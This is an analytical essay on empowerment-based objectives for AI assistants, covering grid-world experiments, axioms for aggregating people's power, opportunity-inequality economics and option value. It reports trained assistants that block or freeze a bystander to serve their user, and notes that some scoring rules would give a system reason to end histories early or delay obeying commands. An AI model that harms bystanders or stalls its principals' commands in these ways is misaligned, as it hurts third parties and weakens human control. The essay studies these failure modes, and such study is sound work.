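To see how the losses happened, Yang and colleagues watched episodes from the layouts with the largest losses. These cases show what can go wrong, but they may not be typical.

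When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to get there. This happened when the assistant maximised the user's influence, but not when it inferred the user's goal. When the assistant could also pull boxes, it took some from the sides of the grid, built a narrow passage and stood in it until the user came that way. Results for this layout varied a lot between training runs, so not every assistant learns to build the passage.

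In another layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box but didn't, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Whether this counts as a loss depends on the baseline. The bystander is worse off than with a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box, but no worse off than with no assistant. Under Krakovna and colleagues' baseline of doing nothing, this is therefore not a loss, though it would be if the assistant had put the box there itself.

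The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. An assistant that maximises the user's influence expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less reason to stop it. They didn't test this explanation separately.

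### When trade-offs add up to a loss

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an assistant disempowers a bystander. An action is a trade-off if, compared with what a random assistant would achieve, it raises the user's future influence by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant chooses trade-offs than a random one would in the same situations. If everything else the assistant does raises the bystander's influence by at most ε, the theorem says that the bystander loses overall whenever

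η × δ_B > ε.

For example, 5 extra trade-offs that each cost at least 0.2 bits outweigh gains of 0.6 bits elsewhere.

The theorem is mostly bookkeeping, and its proof doesn't use the user's gain, so the same reasoning would apply to an assistant that harmed the bystander out of spite. It does help explain why the objective matters when the layout is fixed, since two assistants with the same opportunities can differ in how often they take them.

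But multiplying η by δ_B can count one loss several times, because the loss assigned to an action includes everything that happens later. Suppose that opening a door at any of twelve steps would give the bystander 1 bit in total, while keeping it shut helps the user. A random assistant would open the door with a probability of one half at each step. The trained assistant never opens it, so it makes 6 more trade-offs than the random assistant does on average. By definition, each trade-off loses the bystander at least half a bit, so the formula gives a total loss of at least 3 bits, although the bystander could lose only 1.

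If the trained assistant had earlier given the bystander 2 bits that a random assistant wouldn't have, the bystander would be better off overall, yet the condition would still hold because 3 is greater than 2. So the conclusion follows only if each trade-off causes a separate loss.

### Adding the bystander's influence

The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's influence. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, where an agent had to pick up a key before its goal gave any reward. An assistant that maximised only the user's influence disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The same objective did so in a much smaller share of the main experiments, so these layouts seem especially prone to conflict.

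In those 106 layouts, the assistant that maximised the equal-weight sum raised the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user received less reward, and the bystander more, than with the assistant that served only the user.

The improvement in influence was small. In one analysis, the bystander's average influence was 2.08% above the random baseline in the layouts where it improved, and 0.59% below it in the others. The layouts were sorted by result before each group was tested, so a significant rise in the improved group is to be expected. The changes in reward are more convincing because they cover all 106 layouts together.

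Reward also matters more to the user than influence, because it measures whether the user reached any goals. In simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, measures of influence and goal attainment agreed on the best situation only about as often as a coin flip would. A small gain in the bystander's influence could therefore come with a noticeable loss of reward for the user. Still, in the one layout that Yang and colleagues illustrate, both people did better than with a random assistant.

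The weights can change which arrangement scores highest. Suppose one arrangement of the boxes gives the user 2.0 bits and the bystander 1.0, while another gives them 1.6 and 1.5. The equal-weight sum favours the second, by 3.1 to 3.0, but the first scores higher if the bystander's weight is less than 0.8 times the user's. A third arrangement, with 2.7 bits for the user and 0.5 for the bystander, beats both on the equal-weight sum, at 3.2, even though it leaves the bystander with the least influence. An assistant that maximises this sum can therefore still disempower the bystander, as long as the user gains more than the bystander loses.

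Yang and colleagues say that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize." They suggest that an assistant that accepts less reward for its user might fit society's values better, but leave that question open. We can learn from the experiment how equal weights affect each person, but not whether a personal assistant should give a stranger the same weight as its user.

### Where the sum came from

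Yang and colleagues credit the equal-weight sum to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. But the "joint empowerment" in that paper is the capacity between everyone's combined actions and the next state, which treats the group as a single agent instead of adding up individual figures. Joint empowerment can stay high when one person makes all the decisions, so an assistant that maximised it would have no particular reason to protect a bystander.

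The tasks also differed. In one, an agent sends messages that another has to decode. In another, agents spread out over separate landmarks, and a third simulates cars that merge and overtake. Van der Heiden and colleagues added an empowerment term to the ordinary reward and found that the agents earned higher rewards sooner and succeeded more often. They found similar support in three simulated cooperation tasks in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022).

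These agents all shared one reward, so none could do better at another's expense. The results are good evidence that such a term helps partners respond to each other, but they offer very little evidence about how to weigh a user against a bystander who wants something different.

A closer precedent comes from video games. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) controlled a computer character with a weighted sum of its own empowerment (weighted 0.5 by default), the player's empowerment (−0.5), and its potential influence on what the player perceives (0.1). These weights made the character an adversary. In earlier work, a character that maximised the player's empowerment had behaved like a companion. The designers chose the sign of the player's weight to suit the role they wanted, and they could not have derived it from the empowerment figures.

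### Beyond two people on a small grid

We probably can't infer from the grid results how often real assistants harm bystanders. The layout generator places boxes around the user at the start and tries to keep the other boxes off the bystander's path, so the assistant can usually help the user, and the bystander has options to lose. Agents can also easily get in each other's way on a grid of 25 squares.

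The bystander never adapts, but Ben could complain or reserve the car earlier, which might reduce his loss. He could also get an assistant of his own, though that could just as easily start a contest over the car. Yang and colleagues list adaptive bystanders as future work.

With more people, maximising the equal-weight sum could lead to very different behaviour. If an assistant can give ten bystanders 0.15 bits each by taking 1 bit from its user, the sum rises by 0.5, so an assistant maximising the sum should do it. As the number of bystanders grows, the user's options become a small part of the total. Yang and colleagues raise the more practical problem that the assistant would have to know what actions every bystander could take.

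Some work from 2026 covers larger or more realistic settings, but none of it repeats the grid test. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* simulates a flock of 125 agents. Each agent's pursuit of its own empowerment splits the flock into two bands heading in opposite directions. Individual maximisation can therefore have odd effects on a large group, but the simulation has no assistant that serves one member while others are bystanders.

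*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) is closer to the question. It uses language models to simulate markets in which only some consumers have assistants. Sellers might have raised prices to recover what they lost to the assistants, at the expense of people without one. This cost did not appear in thirty simulated markets, where any effect was at most about a dollar a day. Across different kinds of market, whether people without assistants lost or saved money depended on the margin in sellers' fees when the assistants were introduced. This is some evidence that bystanders don't always lose, but it measures money, not what people are able to do.

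Other evidence concerns harms that are harder to count. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes parents who inspected their children's chat histories and screened their prompts, which left the children with less control over their own use of the assistant. It also describes an assistant that broadcast false claims about someone after an impostor told it to. These cases make it plausible that assistants built for one person affect other people in real use, not only in a grid world, but they don't show how often this happens or whether including those people in the sum would prevent it.

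Heitzig and Potham propose an alternative to the plain sum that gives more weight to people with little power. It still needs a test of this kind, and they leave empirical validation to a companion paper.

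## How much each person's options should count

The equal-weight sum that Yang and colleagues tested lets an assistant take options from the bystander whenever the user gains more bits than the bystander loses. One remedy is to make a person's options count for less as she gets more of them. People who accept this still disagree about how steeply the weight should fall.

### From the plain sum to the minimum

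Suppose each person i has Nᵢ sure options. One formula covers most of the familiar rules:

Σ Nᵢ^(−ξ), summed over all the people.

The number ξ (xi) sets the inequality aversion, which is how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone with fewer options. A larger sum is better if ξ is negative, but a smaller sum is better if ξ is positive, because extra options then reduce the sum.

At ξ = −1 the formula is the plain sum. As ξ approaches 0, the ranking approaches the one given by multiplying people's options together, or equivalently by adding up their bits. At exactly 0 every term equals 1, so the formula can't rank anything. As ξ grows, the person with the fewest options increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit only that person's options affect the ranking.

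Sums for different values of ξ are hard to compare, so the table converts each sum into an equal share, which is the number of options each resident would need for an equal split to be just as good as the plan. Under Plan A, Ana has 8 options and Ben has 1, and under Plan B, Ana has 4 and Ben has 3.

| ξ | What the rule looks at | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | plain sum | 4.5 | 3.5 |
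| near 0 | sum of bits | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| 1 | sum of reciprocals | 1.78 | 3.43 |
| 2 | sum of squared reciprocals | 1.40 | 3.39 |
| very large | fewest options | 1 | 3 |

The plans tie at ξ ≈ −0.39, so only the plain sum and rules close to it favour Plan A. If the six departures to the city count as one option, Ana has 3 options under Plan A. Plan B then gives both residents more options than Plan A does, so it is better for every ξ.

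The shared car in Plan C is a harder case. Suppose again that Ana and Ben each want it half the time, independently, and that when both want it, the town either gives Ana priority or tosses a coin. An option that succeeds with probability p counts here as p², as in Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power with an exponent of 2 and no discounting. With a coin toss, someone who wants the car gets it three times in four, so each resident has 2 + 2 × 0.75² = 3.125 effective options. If Ana has priority, she has 4 and Ben has 2 + 2 × 0.5² = 2.5.

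| Rule for the car | Plain sum | Sum of bits | Sum of reciprocals (smaller is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has priority | 6.5 | 3.32 | 0.65 |
| Coin toss | 6.25 | 3.29 | 0.64 |

The sum of bits is higher when Ana gets priority, because squaring adds more for her complete reliability than it subtracts for Ben's bad luck. The coin toss scores higher only when ξ is above about 0.43. So even people who agree that the plain sum is wrong can rank the two options differently if they choose different values of ξ.

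Maximising the product, the rule in the middle of the family, can be defended without starting from equality. *Opportunities as chances*, by the economists Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani, treats people's opportunities as chances of success and recommends maximising their product, which is the probability that everybody succeeds if the chances are independent. The argument rests on a liberal principle that when someone has suffered damage without harming anyone else, society should not interfere with them.

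That reading fails for the car. The product of the residents' chances of getting the trip they want is 0.875², or about 0.77, with the coin toss and 0.75 with priority for Ana. But under either rule, both residents get what they want only when they don't both want the car, which is 75% of the time. The higher product with the coin toss therefore doesn't reflect a higher probability that everybody succeeds.

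### Nine axioms for a group's power

Heitzig and Potham derive a version of the formula with positive ξ. They write I for a person's individual power in bits and P for the power of everyone at a given moment, and they propose these axioms:

- **P0, individualism.** P depends only on the amounts of individual power.
- **P1, anonymity.** It doesn't matter who has which amount.
- **P2, continuity and monotonicity.** P changes continuously with each person's power and rises when anyone's power rises.
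- **P3, independence.** If a person has the same power in two situations, how much she has doesn't affect which situation is better.
- **P4, disempowerment focus.** Adding a person whose power grows without limit leaves P unchanged in the limit.
- **P5, delay invariance.** Multiplying everyone's capabilities by the same discount doesn't change which of two situations is better.
- **P6, inequality aversion.** Moving bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as the move doesn't reverse their order.
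- **P7, limited trade-off.** Some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to another who started with the same power.
- **P8, additivity for one person.** If there is only one person and two situations don't affect each other, P over both together is the sum of the separate values.

P0 reduces a situation to a list of numbers. P1 to P3 then imply that situations are ranked by adding up f(I) across people, where f is some increasing function that is the same for everyone. This is the theorem by Debreu that was also used to combine one person's goals. P4 makes f the same for any number of people and requires f(I) to approach 0 as I grows.

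A common delay takes the same number of bits from everyone, so P5 requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone loses the same number of bits. Only three kinds of function allow this, apart from constants: 2^(ξI), I itself and −2^(−ξI), with ξ positive. The first gives the rules near the plain sum, the second gives the sum of bits, and the third gives the rules that favour people with little power.

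Of the three functions, only −2^(−ξI) satisfies P6, because only its slope falls as I rises. It is also the only one that satisfies P7, because the other two have no ceiling, so a large enough gain to one person could make up for any loss to another.

P8 settles the last step, because it requires a logarithm for the same reason that individual power did. The result is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all the people.

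With sure options, 2^(−ξI) equals N^(−ξ), so P ranks situations the same way as the formula above. With one person, P equals ξI, so values of P for different ξ are not on the same scale.

Heitzig and Potham note that they can't require additivity for several people. For example, if Ana and Ben each have 1 bit on Saturday and 1 bit on Sunday, then at ξ = 1 each day scores −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. But over the whole weekend they each have 2 bits, and the score is −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1.

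The theorem doesn't need P6 or P7. P4 already rules out both 2^(ξI) and I, because they grow without limit and P4 requires f to approach 0. So someone who objects to the strong preference for equality can't avoid it by rejecting only the axiom called inequality aversion. She also has to reject P4 or one of the earlier axioms.

Heitzig and Potham had used the same function in the 2025 version without this derivation. They chose it as a common type of inequality aversion, under which the ranking of two situations stays the same if everyone's number of options doubles in both.

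### How much weight Ben gets

At ξ = 1, Plan A scores −log₂(1/8 + 1) = −0.17 and Plan B scores −log₂(1/4 + 1/3) = 0.78. A negative score means the reciprocals add up to more than 1, which is bound to happen in any large group. It doesn't mean the residents would be better off with no options.

The formula has no explicit weights for people, but we can work them out. For a small change in someone's power, the effect on P is proportional to 2^(−ξI). Under Plan A at ξ = 1, Ben's term is 1 and Ana's is 1/8, so Ben has 1/1.125, or 89%, of the total weight. Under Plan B he has 57%.

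These weights apply per bit. The difference per option is larger, because an extra option adds fewer bits to a longer list. Under Plan A, a second option for Ben would raise P from −0.17 to 0.68, while a ninth option for Ana would raise it only to −0.15. No number of extra options for Ana could bring P above 0 while Ben can reach only the shop.

The formula also disagrees with the equal-weight sum in the earlier example with three arrangements of boxes. The sum was highest for the arrangement that gave the user 2.7 bits and the bystander 0.5. At ξ = 1, P ranks that arrangement last, at 0.22, and ranks the one that gave the user 1.6 bits and the bystander 1.5 first, at 0.55. P1 rules out giving the assistant's user priority for being its user, which suits a public service better than a personal assistant.

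### One person's last choice

Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each, and one of them drops to 0. Heitzig and Potham deduce that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains to the other k people can make up for that person's loss.

Before the loss, the k + 1 people together contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) to the sum, and this contribution is at most 1 if k is small enough. Afterwards, the person with no choice contributes 1 alone, and the others still contribute more than 0, however many options they have gained. The sum therefore rises, and P falls.

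At ξ = 1 the corollary protects her against one other person, at ξ = 2 against 3, at ξ = 3 against 7, and at ξ = 10 against 1,023. Protecting one person's last bit against everyone else on Earth would take a ξ of about 33.

Calling a person's last choice protected overstates the protection at ξ = 1. Taking away Ben's last choice would raise P if it let two other people go from 2 options to more than 4 each. He is better protected against gains to people who already have plenty of options, because their terms are small and can't shrink much further. If the others have 3 bits (8 options) each, at least 5 of them would have to gain to outweigh his loss.

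Gains to other people can more easily make up for a person's loss if that person still has plenty of options. For example, if someone with 20 options loses one, then at ξ = 1 either two extra options for another person with 20 or five for a person with 40 would make up for it. Heitzig and Potham give a general version of this example.

They defend this degree of inequality aversion by appealing to minimal individual rights, roughly the idea that each person should control at least some choices, however much others would gain by taking them away. They admit that some of the axioms may look extreme.

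The defence justifies only part of what the formula does. A right usually protects a particular choice, such as whom to marry, but the formula would protect a last choice between two buses to the same city just as strongly if the list counted them separately. The formula also protects people who are far above any minimum. At ξ = 1, no gain to one other person with 1,000 options can make up for cutting someone from 1,000 options to 500, by the same arithmetic that protects a last bit. Minimal rights can't explain why that loss should be beyond compensation. A town that wants to protect a minimum would do better to name it and protect it separately, then choose a lower ξ for everything above it.

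The proposal is also still theoretical. Heitzig and Potham prove what their axioms imply and analyse simple cases, but they don't test how people fare under different values of ξ. The 2025 version includes a small grid-world experiment in which a robot learned, in all five training runs, to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way without being told her goal. But the grid world had only one person in it, so the experiment couldn't test how the formula divides power between people.

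### Equality of bits or of options?

Under P6, moving bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must count as an improvement. This is much more demanding than the same requirement for options. Suppose one person has 1,024 options (10 bits) and another has 256 (8 bits). Moving one bit leaves both with 512 options. This counts as an improvement under P6, even though the first person loses 512 options, the second gains only 256, and neither was short of options before.

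This transfer leaves the sum of bits unchanged, and dividing a fixed number of options equally already gives the highest sum. Someone who thinks that equality matters only because extra options are worth less to people who have many can therefore use the sum of bits without adjusting it. She needs a further reason to accept a positive ξ, for example that it is unfair for some people to have far more power than others.

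The difference matters when an AI system distributes resources. Heitzig and Potham suggest that power in bits might grow in proportion to money, because a person can pay others to make independent choices in her favour. Suppose each of 10 units of money buys one more binary choice. Splitting the money equally between two people gives each of them 32 combinations of choices, while giving it all to one person gives her 1,024 and leaves the other with 1.

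The plain sum is higher when everything goes to one person, at 1,025 against 64, and the sum of bits is the same for both splits. At ξ = 1, P is 4 for the equal split and just below 0 for the unequal one. Here a positive ξ ranks the equal split higher, as most people would want, so the example with 1,024 and 256 options is not enough reason to reject P6.

An unequal split can give a higher P when dividing something makes it useless. If a whole car gives its owner 2 bits and half a car gives 0 bits, P is higher when one person gets the car. Heitzig and Potham's condition for preferring an unequal split is that power rises steeply enough with the amount a person has, and the car is an extreme case.

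P5 has a technical flaw that keeps it from ever applying. It compares a situation with one in which every capability is smaller by the same factor. But Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one goal, so each person always has a goal with a capability of exactly 1, which a delay can't reduce.

The proof avoids the problem by assuming that everyone's power can take any value and that a delay lowers it by the same number of bits for everyone. Real delays may not work that way. Suppose Ana can stay at home or take one of 7 trips, Ben can stay at home or take one trip, and a delay halves what each trip contributes to their totals. Ana's effective options fall from 8 to 4.5, a loss of 0.83 bits, while Ben's fall from 2 to 1.5, a loss of 0.42 bits. We can repair P5 by requiring directly that equal losses in bits for everyone leave the ranking unchanged, but then a delay no longer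 justifies P5.

### What happens when the population changes

P4 requires only that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged, but together with P2 it implies that adding anyone with less power lowers P. The function f rises towards 0 without reaching it, so every person contributes a negative amount. If a third resident with 3 bits joins Ana and Ben under Plan B, P falls from 0.78 to 0.50, even though the newcomer has as many options as Ana has under Plan A and nobody else loses any.

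Doubling the population without changing how options are distributed always lowers P by exactly 1 bit. If a town under Plan B had two residents with Ana's options and two with Ben's, its P would therefore be −0.22. That is lower than the −0.17 for two residents under Plan A, even though one of those two can get only to the shop. It is hard to believe that the larger town is worse in any way that should guide policy.

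The obvious fix is to average the terms instead of adding them. This leaves the ranking unchanged for a fixed group and satisfies every axiom except P4. Plan B then scores 1.78, and adding the third resident raises the score to 2.08. But a newcomer with only 1 bit would lower it to 1.47, even if she was glad to come and took nothing from anyone. The score would also rise if the least powerful resident left.

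This problem doesn't arise when the sum includes the same people in every situation the AI system compares. A resident who died would stay in the sum with at most a few bits, so her death would lower P. The problem becomes serious for a system that can affect how many people are born, or who belongs to the group it serves. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics and with identifying who counts as human in very large settings, but they don't propose a solution. Until there is one, it seems safest to use P only to compare situations with a fixed set of people.

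### Power that belongs to a group

P0 has the limits of any individualist measure. In the locked room, where one prisoner's departure traps the other nine, each prisoner has 1 bit if nobody else is expected to leave. At ξ = 1, P is −2.32, the same as in a room with an open door. No value of ξ distinguishes the two rooms, because the formula's ten inputs are the same for both.

Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in a footnote: measure every group's capability to attain collective goals, then base P on all of these figures together. This would include two people's joint ability to open a vault that needs both their keys, but it brings back the problem of deciding which of the many possible groups should count, and how much.

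They also say they haven't studied how people can influence one another's power. If Ana could take away most of Ben's options but probably won't, his individual power stays high and his dependence on her barely affects P. Giving more weight to people with little power helps Ben only if his measured power is low.

### Measuring inequality by itself

Economists have also tried to measure how unequal people's opportunities are, separately from how good a situation is overall. Laurence Kranich's *Equitable opportunities* (1996) considers two people with finite option sets. It gives axioms for a simple rule that ranks a situation as more equitable when the difference between their numbers of options is smaller. That difference is 7 under Plan A, 1 under Plan B and, if we ignore the shared car, 0 under Plan C. For larger groups, the paper characterises the rankings that have a linear representation.

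This rule can't replace P. If the town took away all of Ana's trips under Plan A except the one to the shop, the difference would fall from 7 to 0, although nobody had gained anything. At ξ = 1, P would fall from −0.17 to −1. Measures of inequality also have to violate P3. On Kranich's rule, for example, whether it is more equal for Ben to have 3 options or 5 depends on whether Ana has 3 or 5.

A more ambitious project is to copy the theory of income inequality. For incomes with the same total, a classic theorem shows that three ways of calling one distribution at least as equal as another always agree:

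- For every number k, the poorest k people together have at least as much (the Lorenz criterion).
- We can get to it from the other distribution by moving money from richer people to poorer ones without reversing their order.
- Every inequality-averse measure of welfare ranks it at least as high.

In *The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality*, Ok and Kranich (1995) prove a version of this theorem for two people whose option sets we rank by counting. In their "transfer", the person with fewer options gets one that the other person has, and the other person keeps it too. If the two have the same number of options but different sets, each gets an option from the other in this way. Under Plan A, for example, Ben could get the trip to the sea while Ana keeps hers.

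The link between the Lorenz criterion and transfers is the substantial part of their result. The part about welfare measures adds less, because they define inequality-averse measures as those that respect the Lorenz ranking. Copying also models a bus with free seats better than it models a car, because Ana loses some use of the car if Ben gets to use it.

Ok and Kranich's ranking differs from the difference rule even in simple cases. If Ana can reach the city and the sea while Ben can reach the sea and the hills, the difference in their number of options is 0, the same as if both could reach all three places. Ok and Kranich rank the second case, where the sets are identical, as more equal. This seems right, since two people with equally many options may still lack access to quite different things.

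The ranking also can't compare many pairs of situations, because it applies only when the same options are available to at least one person in each. Ok and Kranich extend it so that inequality rises when the person with more options gets another. The extended ranking still can't compare Plan A with Plan B, since only Plan B includes the lake. If Plan B left out the lake, it would rank as more equal than Plan A.

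### Why counting returns

Ok and Kranich rank option sets by counting options because it is simple. They don't claim that this is the best method, and they regard its neglect of preferences as a major shortcoming. But they give an example showing how easily transfers fail under other rankings.

Suppose everyone prefers the sea to the city and the shop. Ben can reach only the sea, while Ana can reach the city and the shop. If we rank sets by their number of options and break ties by the best option, Ana is ahead, with 2 options to Ben's 1. But if Ben also gets either of her options, they both have 2, and he moves ahead because he has the sea. Every transfer reverses their order, so the theory allows none, and they cannot reach an equal situation step by step.

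Ok (1997), in *On opportunity inequality measurement*, shows that the difficulty is general, since it is "essentially impossible" to extend the principle behind income transfers to option sets unless one ranks the sets only by the number of options they contain. The likely reason is that a euro adds one euro to anybody's income, whereas the value of an option usually depends on what else is in the set. A second bus to the city adds little for Ana but a lot for someone who can reach only the shop. Counting removes this difference by giving every new option the same value.

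This result doesn't refute the measures that discount duplicates or Heitzig and Potham's formula. P6 is about transferring bits of power between people, not particular options, so it works with any numerical measure of individual power. But a town can't transfer bits directly. It can only add, remove or share particular options, and it has to recalculate everyone's power after each change to find out whether power became more equal.

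Options can't be counted when the set is continuous, such as all the bundles of goods that a person can afford. *Equitable opportunities in economic environments* (Kranich 1996) gives conditions under which a numerical function can represent the ranking, showing both how much inequality there is and who has the advantage. This removes the need for a count, but the numbers must then come from something else.

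### Options that everyone has

Another approach starts with the number of options available to everybody. In *Ranking Social Decisions Without Individual Preferences On The Basis Of Opportunities*, Iturbe Ormaetxe, Herrero Blanco and Nieto (1995) study rules that compare this number first and use further criteria only to break ties, and they give axioms for each rule. The same economists returned to the idea in *Ranking opportunity profiles on the basis of the common opportunities* (1998).

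In the town, Ana and Ben have no options in common under Plan A, two under Plan B (the city and the sea) and four under Plan C. This approach therefore puts Plan C first, even though they can't both use the car. It also gives odd results when people have different but equally good options. If Ana can reach ten places and Ben can reach ten others, they have no options in common, so this approach ranks their town below one where both can reach only the shop.

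Arlegi and Nieto's *Equality of opportunities* (1998) establishes when a ranking can rely only on the number of common options and the differences in the sizes of people's sets. These two measures can conflict. For example, a new bus line might give both residents another common option while a second change gives Ana five more trips of her own. Under certain conditions, such conflicts can be resolved only by giving one measure absolute priority and using the other to break ties. A single common option might then outweigh any difference in size. This is as extreme as considering only the person with the fewest options, and it still relies on counting options.

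*Filtral preorders and opportunity inequality* (Savaglio and Vannucci, 2007) reproduces several results from the theory of income inequality without counting options. It uses rankings that combine a minimum threshold with inclusion. Any set below the threshold counts as no better than having nothing. Above the threshold, one set ranks higher than another only if it contains every option in the other. This approach suits a list of basic capabilities that everyone should have, but like other methods without weights, it can't compare two people above the minimum if each has an option that the other lacks.

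## Weighting options over time and across uncertain futures

The rules for sharing options between people compare what everyone has at one moment, but a policy can affect people's options for decades. A town can't add up each year's options, because using an option now can remove or create options later.

Adding up choices separately already overcounted Ana's options for a single weekend, when she had fuel for only one drive, and the error can grow over a longer period. Suppose she gets a free pass for one trip to the sea, valid on any of five days. She can go on one of those days or not at all, which gives six possible weeks, or 2.58 bits. Adding up five separate daily choices between going and staying would give 5 bits. An early choice can also make later ones possible, as when a driving lesson in March lets her drive to the hills in June.

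### Options on shares and on projects

In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price, with no duty to do so. *Theory of rational option pricing* (Merton, 1973) shows that a portfolio of separate options is worth at least as much as one option on the whole portfolio.

Suppose that next year one of two shares will be worth 15 and the other 5, but nobody knows which. Someone with a separate right to buy each for 10 will buy the one that rose and gain 5. Someone with a single right to buy the pair for 20 gains nothing. In general, if xᵢ is the gain or loss from buying share i, then

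Σ max(xᵢ, 0) ≥ max(Σ xᵢ, 0),

because the left side can't be less than zero or less than the plain sum. The same reasoning favours letting Ana decide about each trip on the day over selling her a package that she must accept or refuse whole.

The two separate rights still add up, since buying one share doesn't stop anyone from buying the other. Several rights over one project no longer simply add up, because they interact. Trigeorgis (1993) found in *The Nature of Option Interactions and the Valuation of Investments* that these interactions can be small or large, and positive or negative. They generally depend on the type of options, how far apart they are, their order, and how far each is "in the money", meaning how profitable it would be to use now.

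Suppose the town owns a bus line that will be worth either 160 or 40 next year, with equal chances. A right to sell it for 100 gains 60 in the bad case, so its expected value is 30. A right to sell it to someone else for 90 is worth 25 on its own, but adds nothing if the town can already sell for 100. A right to double the line for 120 is worth 20, which adds to the 30 because the town would double the line only in the good case and sell it only in the bad one.

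Rights can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose renewing the line's licence costs 10, and the line would then earn 8, or 25 if the town also paid 12 to double it. Renewing alone loses money, and doubling is useless without a licence, so each right is worth nothing by itself. Together they are worth 25 − 10 − 12 = 3.

### The value of delay

Suppose the town can build a bus depot on a meadow but can never turn the depot back into a meadow. Building now brings a benefit of 2 this year. From next year on, the depot will be worth either 10 more than the meadow or 8 less, with equal probability, and by then the town will know which.

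| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 2 + 5 − 4 = 3 |
| Wait, then decide without the new information | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Wait, then decide with the new information | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

A planner who overlooks what the town will learn later builds now, because 3 is more than 1, but a planner who takes it into account waits. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, conclude that efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity somewhat. Claude Henry developed the idea in the same year. The OECD calls the gain from waiting quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information that comes from delaying an irreversible commitment.

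This value depends on what one compares waiting with. In the example, learning raises the value of waiting from 1 to 5, a gain of 4. But without information the town would have built now and got 3, so for the decision as a whole the information is worth only 5 − 3 = 2. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the two quantities are distinct and that one bounds the other. Some of his conclusions need changing if the town can build on part of the meadow.

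*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the idea relates to the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment. If their option value is the gain from being able to wait rather than having to choose now or never, it is 5 − 3 = 2 here.

Delay is not good in itself. If the town will learn nothing by waiting, it just loses the first year's benefit. If it could learn only by trying out a small depot, the need for information would be a reason to build one. And a measure that already accounts for people learning what they want before choosing, as Kreps's formula does, includes the value of waiting, so adding quasi-option value would count it twice.

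### A rule for time

Heitzig and Potham apply their axiomatic method to time as well. They start from P, the power of everyone at a given moment, and give each history, or sequence of moments, a score T. Their axioms are:

- **T1, momentism.** T depends only on the values of P in the history.
- **T2, continuity and monotonicity.** T changes continuously with each P and rises when any P rises.
- **T3, independence.** If two histories have the same P at some moment, its level there doesn't affect which history is better.
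- **T4, disempowerment focus.** Adding a final moment at which everyone's power grows without limit leaves T unchanged.
- **T5, prefix independence.** Adding the same first moment to two histories doesn't change their order.
- **T6, impatience.** Swapping the first two moments so that the one with more power comes first raises T.
- **T7, delay invariance.** Lowering P by the same amount at every moment doesn't change which history is better.
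- **T8, additivity in a simple case.** For one person and a single step, the scores of two situations that don't affect each other add up.

T1 to T3 imply that histories rank by a sum with one term per moment. By T5, each moment's term uses the same function as the one before, multiplied by a constant γ, and T6 makes γ less than 1. T7 then leaves three types of function, and T8 fixes the scale. If u counts the steps from now, the candidates are:

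| Score of a history | Attitude to uneven power |
|---|---|
| Σ γᵘ Pᵤ | indifferent |
| log₂ Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηPᵤ), with η negative | favours peaks |
| −log₂ Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηPᵤ), with η positive | favours steady power |

Heitzig and Potham choose the last form to give the AI system a reason to even out power over time. T4 already requires this choice, because the other two scores keep growing as power at the final moment grows. Anyone who prefers the plain discounted sum therefore has to reject T4.

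The number η (eta) sets how strongly the score favours steadiness. Without discounting, alternating between 3 bits and 0 scores the same as a steady 0.83 bits when η = 1, and the same as a steady 0.49 bits when η = 2.

T4 also gives a history a lower score as it gets longer, because every moment with finite power adds a positive amount to the sum inside the logarithm. At η = 1 without discounting, two moments at 3 bits score 2, while four such moments score 1. A system that could end the history early would therefore have a reason to do so, even if everyone was doing well. The score is safer if all histories have the same length or if the last state repeats forever. Heitzig and Potham repeat the last state in an example where people can destroy the robot, but their general model allows histories to end at different times.

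Another worry is that the formula rewards keeping options unused. Suppose Ana has a pass that gives her 3 bits until she uses it and 0 bits afterwards, and there are four days. If she uses it at the end of the first day, the sum is 1/8 + 3 and T is −1.64. If she keeps it until the last day, the sum is 4/8 and T is higher, at 1, even though people want such a pass in order to use it.

Heitzig and Potham note that when a command is irreversible, delaying it lets a person keep the power to decide for longer. They argue that the system will eventually obey, because otherwise she could not attain the goal at all. This rules out permanent refusal but not a long delay. The discounting within goal-attainment capability favors obeying sooner, so the length of the delay depends on the discount factors.

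### A rule for chance

The last step combines the histories that might happen into one number, L. The axioms for chance again allow three forms: a plain average of T, one that favours gambles and one that avoids them. There is no counterpart to T4 here, so the choice is a real one. Heitzig and Potham choose aversion because they want the system to reduce uncertainty. With T written out, the result is

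L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηPᵤ))^ρ], with ρ greater than 0,

where E is the average over histories, weighted by their probabilities.

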